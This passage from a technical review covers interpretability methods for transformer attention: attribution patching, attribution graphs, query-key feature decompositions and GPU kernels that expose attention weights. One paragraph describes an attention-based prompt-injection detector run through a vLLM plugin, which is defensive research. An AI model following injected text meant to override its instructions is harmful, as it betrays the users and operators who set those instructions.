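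This does not contradict Kramár and colleagues, because the two papers patched different things. Zhang and Wang tested head outputs and MLP activations. A head output comes after that head's softmax, so only softmaxes in later layers can distort the estimate of its effect. A query or key goes directly into a softmax, and recomputing that softmax removes a large error. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different units.

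Their correction adds a second-order term:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the result with respect to the activation. Computing it in full would take a great deal of computation, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass per component. For large patches, the method divides the change into several steps and recalculates the gradient and the second-order term at each one.

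In the softmax example, the true value is −8.78. The second-order term improves the estimate only from −0.20 to −0.98, because the curvature is also small where the softmax is saturated. Five steps give −9.20, which is much closer, because the later steps reach the region where the weight changes quickly.

Zhang and Wang's experiments show the same difference. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

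| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |

A single step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a second-order approximation. Even five steps left a large error on factual recall in Gemma.

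Zhang and Wang decide which components need correcting by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. This flagged 40 per cent of all components, but only 36 per cent of those had errors that large. In GPT-2, correcting only the components with a ratio above 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28 per cent of the computation.

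One of the flagged components was head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which ranks 7th by its true effect on the indirect object task. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a researcher who tested only the 20 highest-ranked heads with real patches would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, while Wang and colleagues identified it as one of the two main previous-token heads, which supply the induction heads' keys.

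### Compensation and unrealistic states

Even an exact patch can understate a head's role, because other heads may take over. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads began copying the name, and one head that had been working against the right answer started to support it. They called eight of the replacements backup name movers. The mechanism remains unclear, but they guessed that these heads arise because training with dropout rewards a model for tolerating missing parts.

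A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing in the normal run. Path patching straight to the logits avoids some of this compensation by holding other heads fixed, but it can't find heads that contribute only through other heads. Kramár and colleagues point out that a component at any token before the last has no direct effect on the next-token prediction.

Redundancy also makes it hard to show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when they disabled all other heads. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. When they chose the heads at random, the circuit and the model gave similar results. But they also searched for the worst cases, and found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart,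 almost as much as the original logit difference of 3.56.

Knockouts can also put a model in a state it would never reach by itself. A softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, but a knockout does, often in every head over several layers. Wang and colleagues found that replacing head outputs with zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later layers rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced the outputs with averages from the three-name prompts, although a model may never produce an exact average either.

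Kramár and colleagues define their patches using only activations from real prompts, so each value is realistic by itself, but it may not occur alongside the other values in the run. In the final run of a path patch, for example, the name mover head computes its query as if one earlier head had read a different sentence, while its keys and values come from the original sentence. The result shows how the model responds to that combination. This is useful for testing a route, but the model may never perform the same computation on ordinary text.

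A circuit may also apply only to prompts like those used to find it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day, so that her name also appeared twice before the model had to predict a name. GPT-2 then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The researchers had predicted that a second repeated name would cause errors, but they could not fully explain how the model processed these sentences. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the prompts used to map the circuit.

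## Tracing learned features through attention

The experiments above treat whole attention heads as the parts of a mechanism, but one head can do several unrelated jobs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of heads that continue sequences, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", and also handle acronyms and copying. Researchers therefore also trace smaller units, called features, which they learn from a model's activations. The best-known way of tracing features doesn't show why heads attend where they do, and it wouldn't even if the model materialised every attention weight.

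### Features and transcoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that becomes active on an identifiable kind of text, such as names of aunts and uncles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of these directions by rebuilding activation vectors from only a few of them at a time. A transcoder works similarly, but it predicts a block's output from that block's input, so it can replace an MLP block, with features in place of neurons.

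In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original model was more than 80 per cent confident, which made it fairly hard.

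### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct, and hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at the values observed on that prompt. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

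The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Each edge measures the direct contribution of one node to another. For example, suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 5, a head gives that feature's token an attention weight of 0.8, and the head's value and output matrices carry the feature to a later "say Sally" feature with a strength of 0.5. The edge between the two features is then 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.

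This arithmetic works because the attention weights are fixed. A head with fixed weights is a linear map from earlier tokens to later ones, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to that feature's input. If the weights could vary, a change in the "Sally" feature might also change the key at that token, and therefore the attention weight of 0.8, so the contribution would no longer be a simple product.

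The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes while losing 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. The error terms guarantee an exact match with the original output, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by changing features and observing the results. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

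### What fixed attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs account for the information that moves between tokens but not for why the model moved it. They found that this made the graphs "essentially useless" on some prompts. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the prediction, which means the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. The graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

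The same problem occurred with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but leaves out the step in which the model picks out 1945 as correct.

This gap comes from the method, not the GPU. A researcher can build the graph without a table of attention weights, because a fused backward kernel returns a gradient for the values that already treats the weights as constants. The researcher only has to block the gradients for the queries and keys.

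*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) instead calls the attention pattern "already legible", because anyone can plot it, and considers the content that heads move to be the opaque half of attention. A plot does show where a head attends, but the "Sally" example shows that it doesn't always explain why. Treating attention as fixed remains common practice. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, treats the attention weights as constants and leaves their causes to future work.

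### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The attention score offers a way to fill the gap because it is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query token's vector if the key token's vector stays fixed, and the other way round. An SAE writes the residual-stream vector of token $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_k f_k(i)\, d_k + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_k(i)$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the score is

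$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \sum_{k,l} f_k(i)\, f_l(j)\, c_{kl} + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } \varepsilon, \qquad c_{kl} = \frac{(W_Q d_k) \cdot (W_K d_l)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature of the query token with one feature of the key token. The coefficient $c_{kl}$ depends only on the head's parameters and the two feature directions, so a researcher can compute it once and reuse it on any text. With rotary encoding, it also depends on the distance between the tokens.

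The table below works through an invented version of the "Sally" prompt. The query comes from the second "Aunt" and the key from "Sally". The numbers in brackets are activations, and each cell is the product of two activations and a coefficient.

| | Key feature: follows "Aunt" (3) | Key feature: first name (2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature: this token is "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 3.2 |
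| Query feature: a name comes next (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

Most of the score of 4.1 comes from matching "this token is 'Aunt'" with "follows 'Aunt'", and a smaller part comes from a general preference for names.

The terms add up to the exact score for any dictionary of features, good or bad, once the error terms are included. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the model uses those features, and researchers have to test that by intervening on the model. The number of terms is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues report about a hundred active features per token, which gives around 10,000 feature pairs for each head and each pair of tokens.

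### Anthropic's query-key attributions

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this decomposition to attribution graphs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already analysed how individual features produce attention, but Kamath and colleagues needed a systematic way to find which heads to examine. They calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading, from the same kind of product as in the edge example above.

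The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. But this means edges through MLPs are no longer exactly linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to "Sally" both as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed attention scores, leaving the content available to the heads unchanged. Claude stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead, so the features affected the answer by influencing which token the heads attended to. The experiment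 needed many heads partly because others compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

Another prompt showed that one attention score can combine independent matches. Claude predicts "Sue" after reading "Aunt Mary Sue" and then a second "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query matched aunt-or-uncle features in the key, but the interactions between these two kinds of features were weak.

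For the multiple-choice question, the decomposition found "correct answer" features on the key side. The heads generally attended to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice reply. Experiments that suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option supported this account, but it is incomplete because error terms hid how the model worked out that 1945 was correct.

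In the most informative case, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive input from "banana", and the input features don't explain why the answers differ. They differ because different heads carry the information. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads" attend to it when the colour doesn't. Together, the "yellow" and "banana" features raise the attention score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads, while the "red" and "banana" features do the reverse.

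Adding a "red" feature to the queries of these heads and suppressing a "yellow" one changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

These results come from individual prompts, and a head may do something else on other text. The method also explains each token's score separately, but attention weights depend on the scores of all the competing tokens. Suppose the invented example also contains another first name, "Tom", which doesn't follow "Aunt". Its score is 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4. If these are the only two tokens, "Sally" gets 94 per cent of the attention. The pair "a name comes next" and "first name" adds 1.2 to both scores, so removing it changes neither weight.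 Removing the pair "this token is 'Aunt'" and "follows 'Aunt'" cuts Sally's share to 43 per cent. A list of the largest terms in Sally's score would include both pairs, although only the second explains why "Sally" gets more attention than "Tom". Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for every token, but they have no automatic way of finding the ones that affect how attention is divided between tokens.

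### Learning features of attention itself

Other methods learn features of the attention block itself. They differ in where their attention weights come from, which determines what they can explain.

| Approach | Source of the attention weights | Explains the content moved | Explains the choice of token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on attention outputs | The original heads | Yes | No |
| Multitoken transcoder | Mixtures of the original heads' patterns | Yes | No |
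| Sparse replacement with its own queries and keys | The replacement | Yes | For the replacement, and for the original only if the two choose alike |
| Decomposition of the original queries and keys | The original heads | Only if combined with an analysis of the values | Yes, as far as the parts are interpretable |

An SAE trained on attention outputs finds features in the information that heads have already moved between tokens. A researcher can divide a feature's activation among heads and source tokens by applying the SAE's encoder to each token's weighted value. This shows which token supplied the content, but it takes the attention weights as given, so like the original attribution graphs, it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token.

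Anthropic described multitoken transcoders in an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread. They replace the attention layer with features that each have a source token and a destination token. Each feature moves between tokens according to its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This method handles features that several heads carry together, but it does not explain the attention patterns.

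He and colleagues went further by building Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a replacement layer that computes its own attention weights. In Pythia-160M, it replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at each token. Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, so its output is easier to interpret than that of an ordinary head. One predicts "you" when the current token came before "you" earlier in the text, a function that two of the original heads share almost equally. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more.

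The evidence that Lorsa explains the original model's choices is weaker. He and colleagues compared three ways of setting its query and key parameters:

| Query and key parameters | Variance in the attention output left unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original and kept fixed | 12.4% |

Lorsa reproduced the outputs slightly better when it could depart from the original queries and keys. He et al. conclude that it learns something that the original parameters don't contain. But Lorsa is trained only to match the block's output, and different attention weights can give the same output, as in the earlier example with values of 10, 20 and 30. Lorsa could therefore reproduce most of the output while attending to different tokens from the original model. Comparing the two sets of attention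 weights would test this more directly than measuring the reconstruction error.

Lorsa's heads are also not fully independent. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 share one set of query and key parameters, because giving each head a smaller set of its own made reconstruction much worse. Most Lorsa heads never become active, a problem that also affects SAEs on attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces part of this problem to the random starting parameters, which are not aligned with the small subspace that attention outputs occupy. Starting Lorsa inside that subspace sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* already generates attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both Lorsa heads and transcoder features.

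### Decomposing the original queries and keys

Several 2026 papers keep the model's own attention and look for better ways to split its scores into parts. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) first separates each query and key into an average and a deviation from it. The product of the average query and a key's deviation shows which tokens a head scores higher regardless of the query. Without position encoding, any term with the average key is the same for every token, so it cancels in an ordinary softmax and researchers can ignore it. In the head the paper examines, one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other.

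In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs no trained dictionary. They choose a property and collect keys that match the query on it and keys that don't, while keeping other properties the same. For each group, they average the products of every query coordinate with every key coordinate. Subtracting one average from the other isolates the interaction due to the property. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of the difference, which splits the matrix into its strongest input and output directions, then gives the subspaces that carry this interaction.

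They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, using prompts that put nine items in nine lettered boxes and ask where one item is. Some heads found the box by the item's identity, which took up 9 or 10 dimensions, and by its place in the list, which took up 2 or 3. Swapping both parts of the key between the correct box and another moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. In a separate test with categories such as fruits and animals, the swap moved only part of the attention, so those heads must use other information too. The method measures how much of each score its features leave unexplained, but it can only find properties that the researcher thought to test.

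*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) deals with the softmax directly. Its method, ACC++, again uses SVD to split the output of every earlier component along the directions that a head's query and key matrices read. It ranks the resulting signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight falls below a threshold. In the invented example, the query feature "a name comes next" adds 0.9 to Sally's score but 1.2 to Tom's. Removing it would raise Sally's weight from 94 to 95 per cent, so a method that measures weights would not count it as a reason for attending to Sally.

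This makes the circuits much smaller. On the indirect object task in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 215 edges, compared with 7,086 under an earlier method that used a linear approximation to the softmax. Removing the chosen signals always lowers the attention weight, because the method keeps removing signals until it does. Separate tests provide better evidence. In these, removing some of the signals often changed performance on the task while hardly altering the residual stream. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal. The descriptions picked out the right text more often than chance for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Beating chance is a weak test, so many of the causes ACC++ finds still have no clear meaning.

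The last group of methods decomposes the model's parameters instead of its activations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaced a layer's query, key and value matrices with its reconstruction and measured how much the attention patterns changed. For one head and one prompt, the average divergence was 0.04, where zero means identical patterns. Removing one query component then raised the divergence to 2.5 and shifted attention sharply to the first token. This directly tests whether a decomposition preserves which tokens a head attends to, although the paper selected this case because the effect was clear. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used similar components to explain a head that works against the right answer in the indirect object task. The head's attention to "Mary" came largely from query components for prepositions and verbs, together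 with a key component for names, and removing these components shifted the attention as expected.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They wrote each query and key matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which makes each attention score a sum over pairs of pieces, even with rotary position encoding. The decomposition is trained to favour pieces that the model can do without on most inputs, even when an adversary chooses which unneeded pieces to remove.

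In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both active on nearly every token, accounted for attention to the previous token. The pair worked across several heads, and removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The same query piece also interacted with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, drawing attention to the last boundary in the text. The head with the strongest previous-token pattern gave only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token and also took part in the boundary pattern. Calling it a "previous-token head" would describe only part of what it does and would miss the other heads that also attend to the previous token.

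## Reading attention weights from fast kernels

Every decomposition of attention described above starts from queries, keys or attention weights taken from the running model. Several groups have built ways to read the weights while using a fused kernel, so that researchers don't have to return to eager attention. Some tools save the kernel's inputs and recompute the weights afterwards, while others change the kernel itself. In practice, each tool returns only part of the attention pattern, and researchers can draw only the conclusions that part supports.

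### Saving the queries and keys

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plugin that leaves vLLM's attention kernel unchanged. A configuration file lists the layers and heads of interest. The plugin saves queries and keys from those layers while the model runs, and an analysis step then uses them to recompute the attention weights of the chosen heads.

vLLM normally records the forward pass as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence of kernel launches that the GPU can replay without running the model's Python code again. PyTorch hooks are Python code, so they don't fire during a replay. By default, version 1 of the plugin therefore makes the copying step part of the recorded graph.

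One use is detecting prompt injection, which is text in a prompt meant to override the model's instructions. Attention Tracker measures how much attention certain heads give to the original instruction and treats a low share as a warning sign. It needs the weights for only the last token of the prompt, so the plugin can save one query per head instead of thousands. Ko and colleagues' example configuration for IBM's Granite-3.1-8B lists 41 heads.

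Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, timed this detector on the same model. A run took 1.060 seconds without detection and 1.072 seconds with it, about 1 per cent more. Asking the model to check the prompt in a separate call instead raised the time to 1.153 seconds, 9 per cent more than without detection. These are single timings with no stated prompt length, so the added time could be different on long inputs.

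A researcher who doesn't know in advance which tokens matter can save the queries and keys of all of them. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) does this in every full-attention layer by feeding each finished transcript of a search agent back through vLLM. Because the model is causal, one pass is enough to compute attention at every point where the agent began to reason. A hook reads the inputs to vLLM's inner attention module, so the saved vectors already include position encoding. For a 35-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, each GPU saves the vectors for its own attention heads, and the two sets are joined afterwards.

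Saving all the queries and keys takes much less space than saving the attention weights. With 32 query heads, 8 key heads, 128 dimensions per head and 16-bit numbers, each token needs about 10 KB per layer. For 32,000 tokens, the total is 328 MB per layer, a two-hundredth of the 65.5 GB needed for the layer's full attention table. Rebuilding the whole table would lose this saving, so these tools rebuild only selected rows or heads.

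A tool can recompute any attention weight, including very small ones, if it saved the right query and keys. If it saved only the last token's query, it can't show how information moved between earlier tokens. The analysis code must also apply the model's masks, score caps and learned sinks.

### One attention head in a robot controller

Some applications need the attention weights while the model is running. The robot controller in *Your Model Already Knows* rebuilds one head's attention map from saved layer inputs and uses it to avoid collisions. The robot has to touch the object it is reaching for and avoid everything else, so the safety filter has to distinguish that object from the others.

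To find a head that reveals the target, the researchers recorded every head's attention in four test episodes. They chose head 3 in layer 12, which gave the most attention to the relevant object. At each control step, the filter recomputes that head's attention from the action tokens to the image tokens. It adds up the attention on each object over several recent frames and divides by the object's area in the image. It treats the highest-scoring object as the target if its lead is large enough, and it treats everything else as an obstacle.

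Reading the attention weights took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 milliseconds for the model to produce a sequence of eight actions. The complete filter took 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 milliseconds available, and spent most of that time finding objects in the camera image and calculating a safe movement.

In the formula as printed, however, the softmax covers only the image tokens. The recomputed weights rank the parts of the image correctly but aren't the model's actual attention weights. If 50 per cent of the head's attention goes to the image in one frame and 5 per cent in the next, both recomputed maps still sum to one, and the filter counts the two frames equally. Dividing by the full softmax denominator would correct this, but it would require the scores for the other tokens too.

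In simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the attention-based filter reduced the average share of episodes with collisions from 71 per cent to 27 per cent. The comparison filter received the true position of one obstacle at the start and never updated it. The attention-based filter tracked every object at every step, so the improvement may come mostly from tracking. With stationary obstacles, where tracking matters less, the attention-based filter had more collisions in seven of eight settings. Giving a tracking filter the true target from the simulator would show how much the attention map contributes.

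A separate test gives better evidence that the head carries useful information. In 80 episodes where the controller recorded attention without using it, early attention to the target object predicted whether the robot would complete the task, with an AUC of 0.89. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.) Early attention to the destination, which was not yet relevant, had an AUC of 0.55. The difference suggests that the prediction depends on where the head attends, not just on how concentrated its attention is. The test doesn't show that the head controls the robot's movement, because nobody intervened on the head.

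### Glassbox and measurements of the whole pattern

Saving individual weights is awkward when a researcher wants to describe the shape of an entire attention pattern. Glassbox, a vLLM plugin from Red Hat AI's safety team, calculates such descriptions without building the full table of attention weights. This account of Glassbox comes from a draft post, dated March 2026, on a preview version of vLLM's website. The post does not appear in vLLM's June 2026 list of published posts.

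Glassbox replaces the code that vLLM calls to run attention. The replacement first runs the normal kernel, then takes the queries and the cached keys and calculates its measurements at set intervals, such as every 32 generated tokens. Several of these measurements need only the product of the table with a test vector $t$. For the table of scores before scaling, $S = QK^\top$, the plugin can change the order of multiplication:

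$$S\,t = Q\,(K^\top t)$$

With 32,000 tokens and 128-dimensional keys, this product takes about 8 million multiplications, whereas calculating every score takes 131 billion. Glassbox repeats such products to estimate the table's largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns.

The softmax prevents the same reordering for attention weights. Glassbox instead runs a fused attention kernel with test vectors in place of the values. The kernel returns a weighted sum of the values it receives, so the choice of values determines what the output measures. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032. If the values were 1, 1, 0 and 0, the kernel would return 0.324, the total weight on the first two tokens.

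The post's example run uses the small model OPT-125m and measures the ratio of the largest singular value of the scores to the second largest. In one head of layer 1, this ratio stayed between 12.5 and 14.4 as the model generated 64 tokens. In a head of layer 3, it fell from 12.2 to 5.3. According to the post, the steady ratio "almost certainly" indicates a head that attends by position.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because scores can change without changing the attention weights. Suppose two queries have scores of (2, 1) and (1, 2) for the same two tokens. The score matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, so their ratio is 3. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the weights the same but raises the ratio to 23. A high ratio may therefore come from a part of the scores that the softmax cancels. Glassbox's measurements of the weights themselves don't have this problem.

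The post leaves Glassbox's computational overhead and its value for detecting errors to later posts. The example server command in the post also turns off CUDA graphs, which would slow the model down even without Glassbox's calculations. A few singular values can't identify which token a head read, so they can't replace the attention weights as evidence for a claim about a particular token.

### Keeping only the large weights

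FlashInspect, the modified attention kernel in Blum and colleagues' ORIGAMI system, returns individual weights, but only those above a threshold chosen by the user.

Since the kernel can't calculate a token's final weight until the end of a row, FlashInspect first calculates a partial weight, which is the exponential of the token's score divided by the running sum. If the partial weight reaches the threshold, the kernel saves the token's position and score. When the row is finished, a second, smaller kernel uses the row's log-sum-exp (LSE) to turn the saved scores into final weights and removes those below the threshold.

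A partial weight can only fall as the kernel reads more tokens, because the token's own exponential stays the same while every new token adds a positive amount to the denominator. (The kernel's running sum can shrink when the maximum changes, but the kernel rescales the exponentials by the same factor.) If the final weight is above the threshold, the partial weight must have been above it too, so FlashInspect can't miss a large weight. The table applies a threshold of 0.2 to the earlier example, which has two tiles of two tokens each.

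| Token | Score | Partial weight | Saved? | Final weight | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.731 | Yes | 0.237 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.269 | Yes | 0.087 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0.644 | Yes | 0.644 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.032 | No | 0.032 | No |

The threshold also limits how much memory the result can take. A row's weights sum to at most one, so no more than 1/threshold of them can reach the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, each query can have at most 100 such weights, however long the text is. For 32,000 tokens, the result has at most 3.2 million entries per head, while the full table has about a billion.

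The list of candidates can be longer, because tokens in early tiles have few competitors. If each tile's highest scores exceeded all earlier scores, every tile could add new candidates. FlashInspect reserves space for 16 times the final maximum and marks the output as incomplete if the space runs out. Blum and colleagues never saw this happen in their experiments.

They measured the cost on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000 tokens:

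| | FlashInspect | Recomputing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average time between tokens | 4.9% | 22.7% |
| Loss of total throughput | 5.2% | 19.9% |

The 22.7 per cent increase is much larger than the 1 per cent that Ko and Chen reported for recomputation, but their detector needs only one token's weights in selected heads. Recomputing more rows or heads takes more work, so recomputation is reasonable when a researcher already knows which few rows to read. FlashInspect is more useful for finding strong links anywhere in a text.

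FlashInspect's main weakness is that it can miss attention spread over many tokens. Suppose a head gives 150 prompt tokens a weight of 0.006 each. Together they receive 90 per cent of its attention, but a threshold of 0.01 removes them all. Subtracting the sum of the returned weights from one shows how much attention is missing (if the model has no learned sinks), but not which tokens received it. The kernel also can't return the weight at a chosen position if that weight is below the threshold. Blum and colleagues write that adding an option to do this would not require structural changes to the kernel.

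### Adding up statistics inside the kernel

Many detectors use attention only through summary statistics, such as the share of attention on the prompt. Volodichev and colleagues modified FlashAttention-2 to return these statistics without returning the weights. They wanted to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that contain claims the supplied text does not support. Their statistics cover only the attention of the answer's tokens, so an ordinary kernel can process the prompt. They sort the statistics by how their software obtains them:

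| Method | Extra work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | Updates extra totals during the normal pass | Entropy, share of attention on the prompt, largest weight |
| Lookup | Recalculates a few scores for each query | Weight on the token itself, the previous token or the first token |
| Rescore | Recalculates every score once | Total attention that each token receives |
| Dense | Stores all the answer tokens' weights | Full attention maps, measures based on graphs |

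Entropy measures how widely a query spreads its attention. It is zero when one token gets all the weight, and it is highest when all tokens get the same weight. The formula contains the logarithm of every final weight, which seems to require the complete row. But the logarithm of a weight is its score minus the LSE, so the formula simplifies:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij} = \text{LSE}_i - \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_{ij}$$

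The remaining sum has the same form as the head output, with scores in place of values. The kernel can keep a running total $B$ of each exponential times its score, and correct it whenever the maximum changes:

$$B' = \alpha B + \sum_{j \in T} p_j s_j, \qquad H = \text{LSE} - \frac{B}{\ell}$$

In the worked example, $B$ is 1 × 2 + 0.368 × 1 = 2.368 after the first tile and 0.368 × 2.368 + 1 × 3 + 0.050 × 0 = 3.871 after the second. Dividing by the running sum of 1.553 gives 2.493. Subtracting that from the LSE of 3.440 gives an entropy of 0.947, compared with 1.386 for equal weights on four tokens.

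This works because every term in the total belongs to the same query and needs the same final correction. The total attention that a token *receives* combines terms from different queries, which need different corrections. Suppose a token has the highest score so far for two queries, so both exponentials are 1. By the end of their rows, its weight might be 0.9 for one query and 0.1 for the other, or 0.5 and 0.2. The exponentials sum to 2 in both cases, but the correct totals are 1.0 and 0.7. The kernel would have to store all the scores or recompute them once it has each query's LSE.

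Volodichev and colleagues recompute the attention weights using the same loop order as the backward pass, which keeps each tile of keys on the chip while the queries pass through. This takes nearly as long as running attention a second time, although it skips the multiplication by the values. They also use this method to count weights above a threshold, since those counts depend on the final LSE. FlashInspect avoids the second pass for large weights by saving candidates.

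The largest attention weight in a row is among the statistics that take the least compute, but how to calculate it depends on the kernel. If the kernel always subtracts the true running maximum, the largest weight is $1/\ell$, or 1/1.553 = 0.644 in the example. FlashAttention-4, which delays rescaling, ended this example with a running sum of 4.221, so the same formula would give 0.237, the weight of a different token. Volodichev and colleagues note that a kernel that delays rescaling would have to track the maximum separately.

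### Cost and accuracy of the statistics

Volodichev and colleagues timed complete forward passes on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, reading statistics from every head in every layer.

| Model | Extra time at 2,000 tokens | Extra time at 35,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | About 170% | 6% |

The relative slowdown falls partly because much of the added time is fixed. On short inputs, the software adds about 60 milliseconds to Qwen3-8B and 47 to Qwen3-0.6B, mostly by running Python code, launching small kernels and waiting for the GPU to return values. In a profile of short Qwen3-8B inputs, the GPU's working time rose by only 5 milliseconds. Better software could remove most of this delay.

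The low figure for long inputs also depends on measuring only the answer's tokens. For a single layer with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, of which 30 per cent belonged to the answer, the fused statistics and lookups together added 12 to 20 per cent to that layer's running time. Including the total attention each token receives raised this to between 39 and 44 per cent. A researcher who wants statistics for every token can therefore expect an overhead far above 1.4 per cent.

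The modified kernels' clearest advantage over storing the weights is that they use less memory. For one 7,200-token input with a 785-token answer, the dense method needed an extra 2.1 GiB and 501 milliseconds, while the modified kernels needed 23 MiB and 53 milliseconds. The dense method was slightly faster for short inputs processed one at a time.

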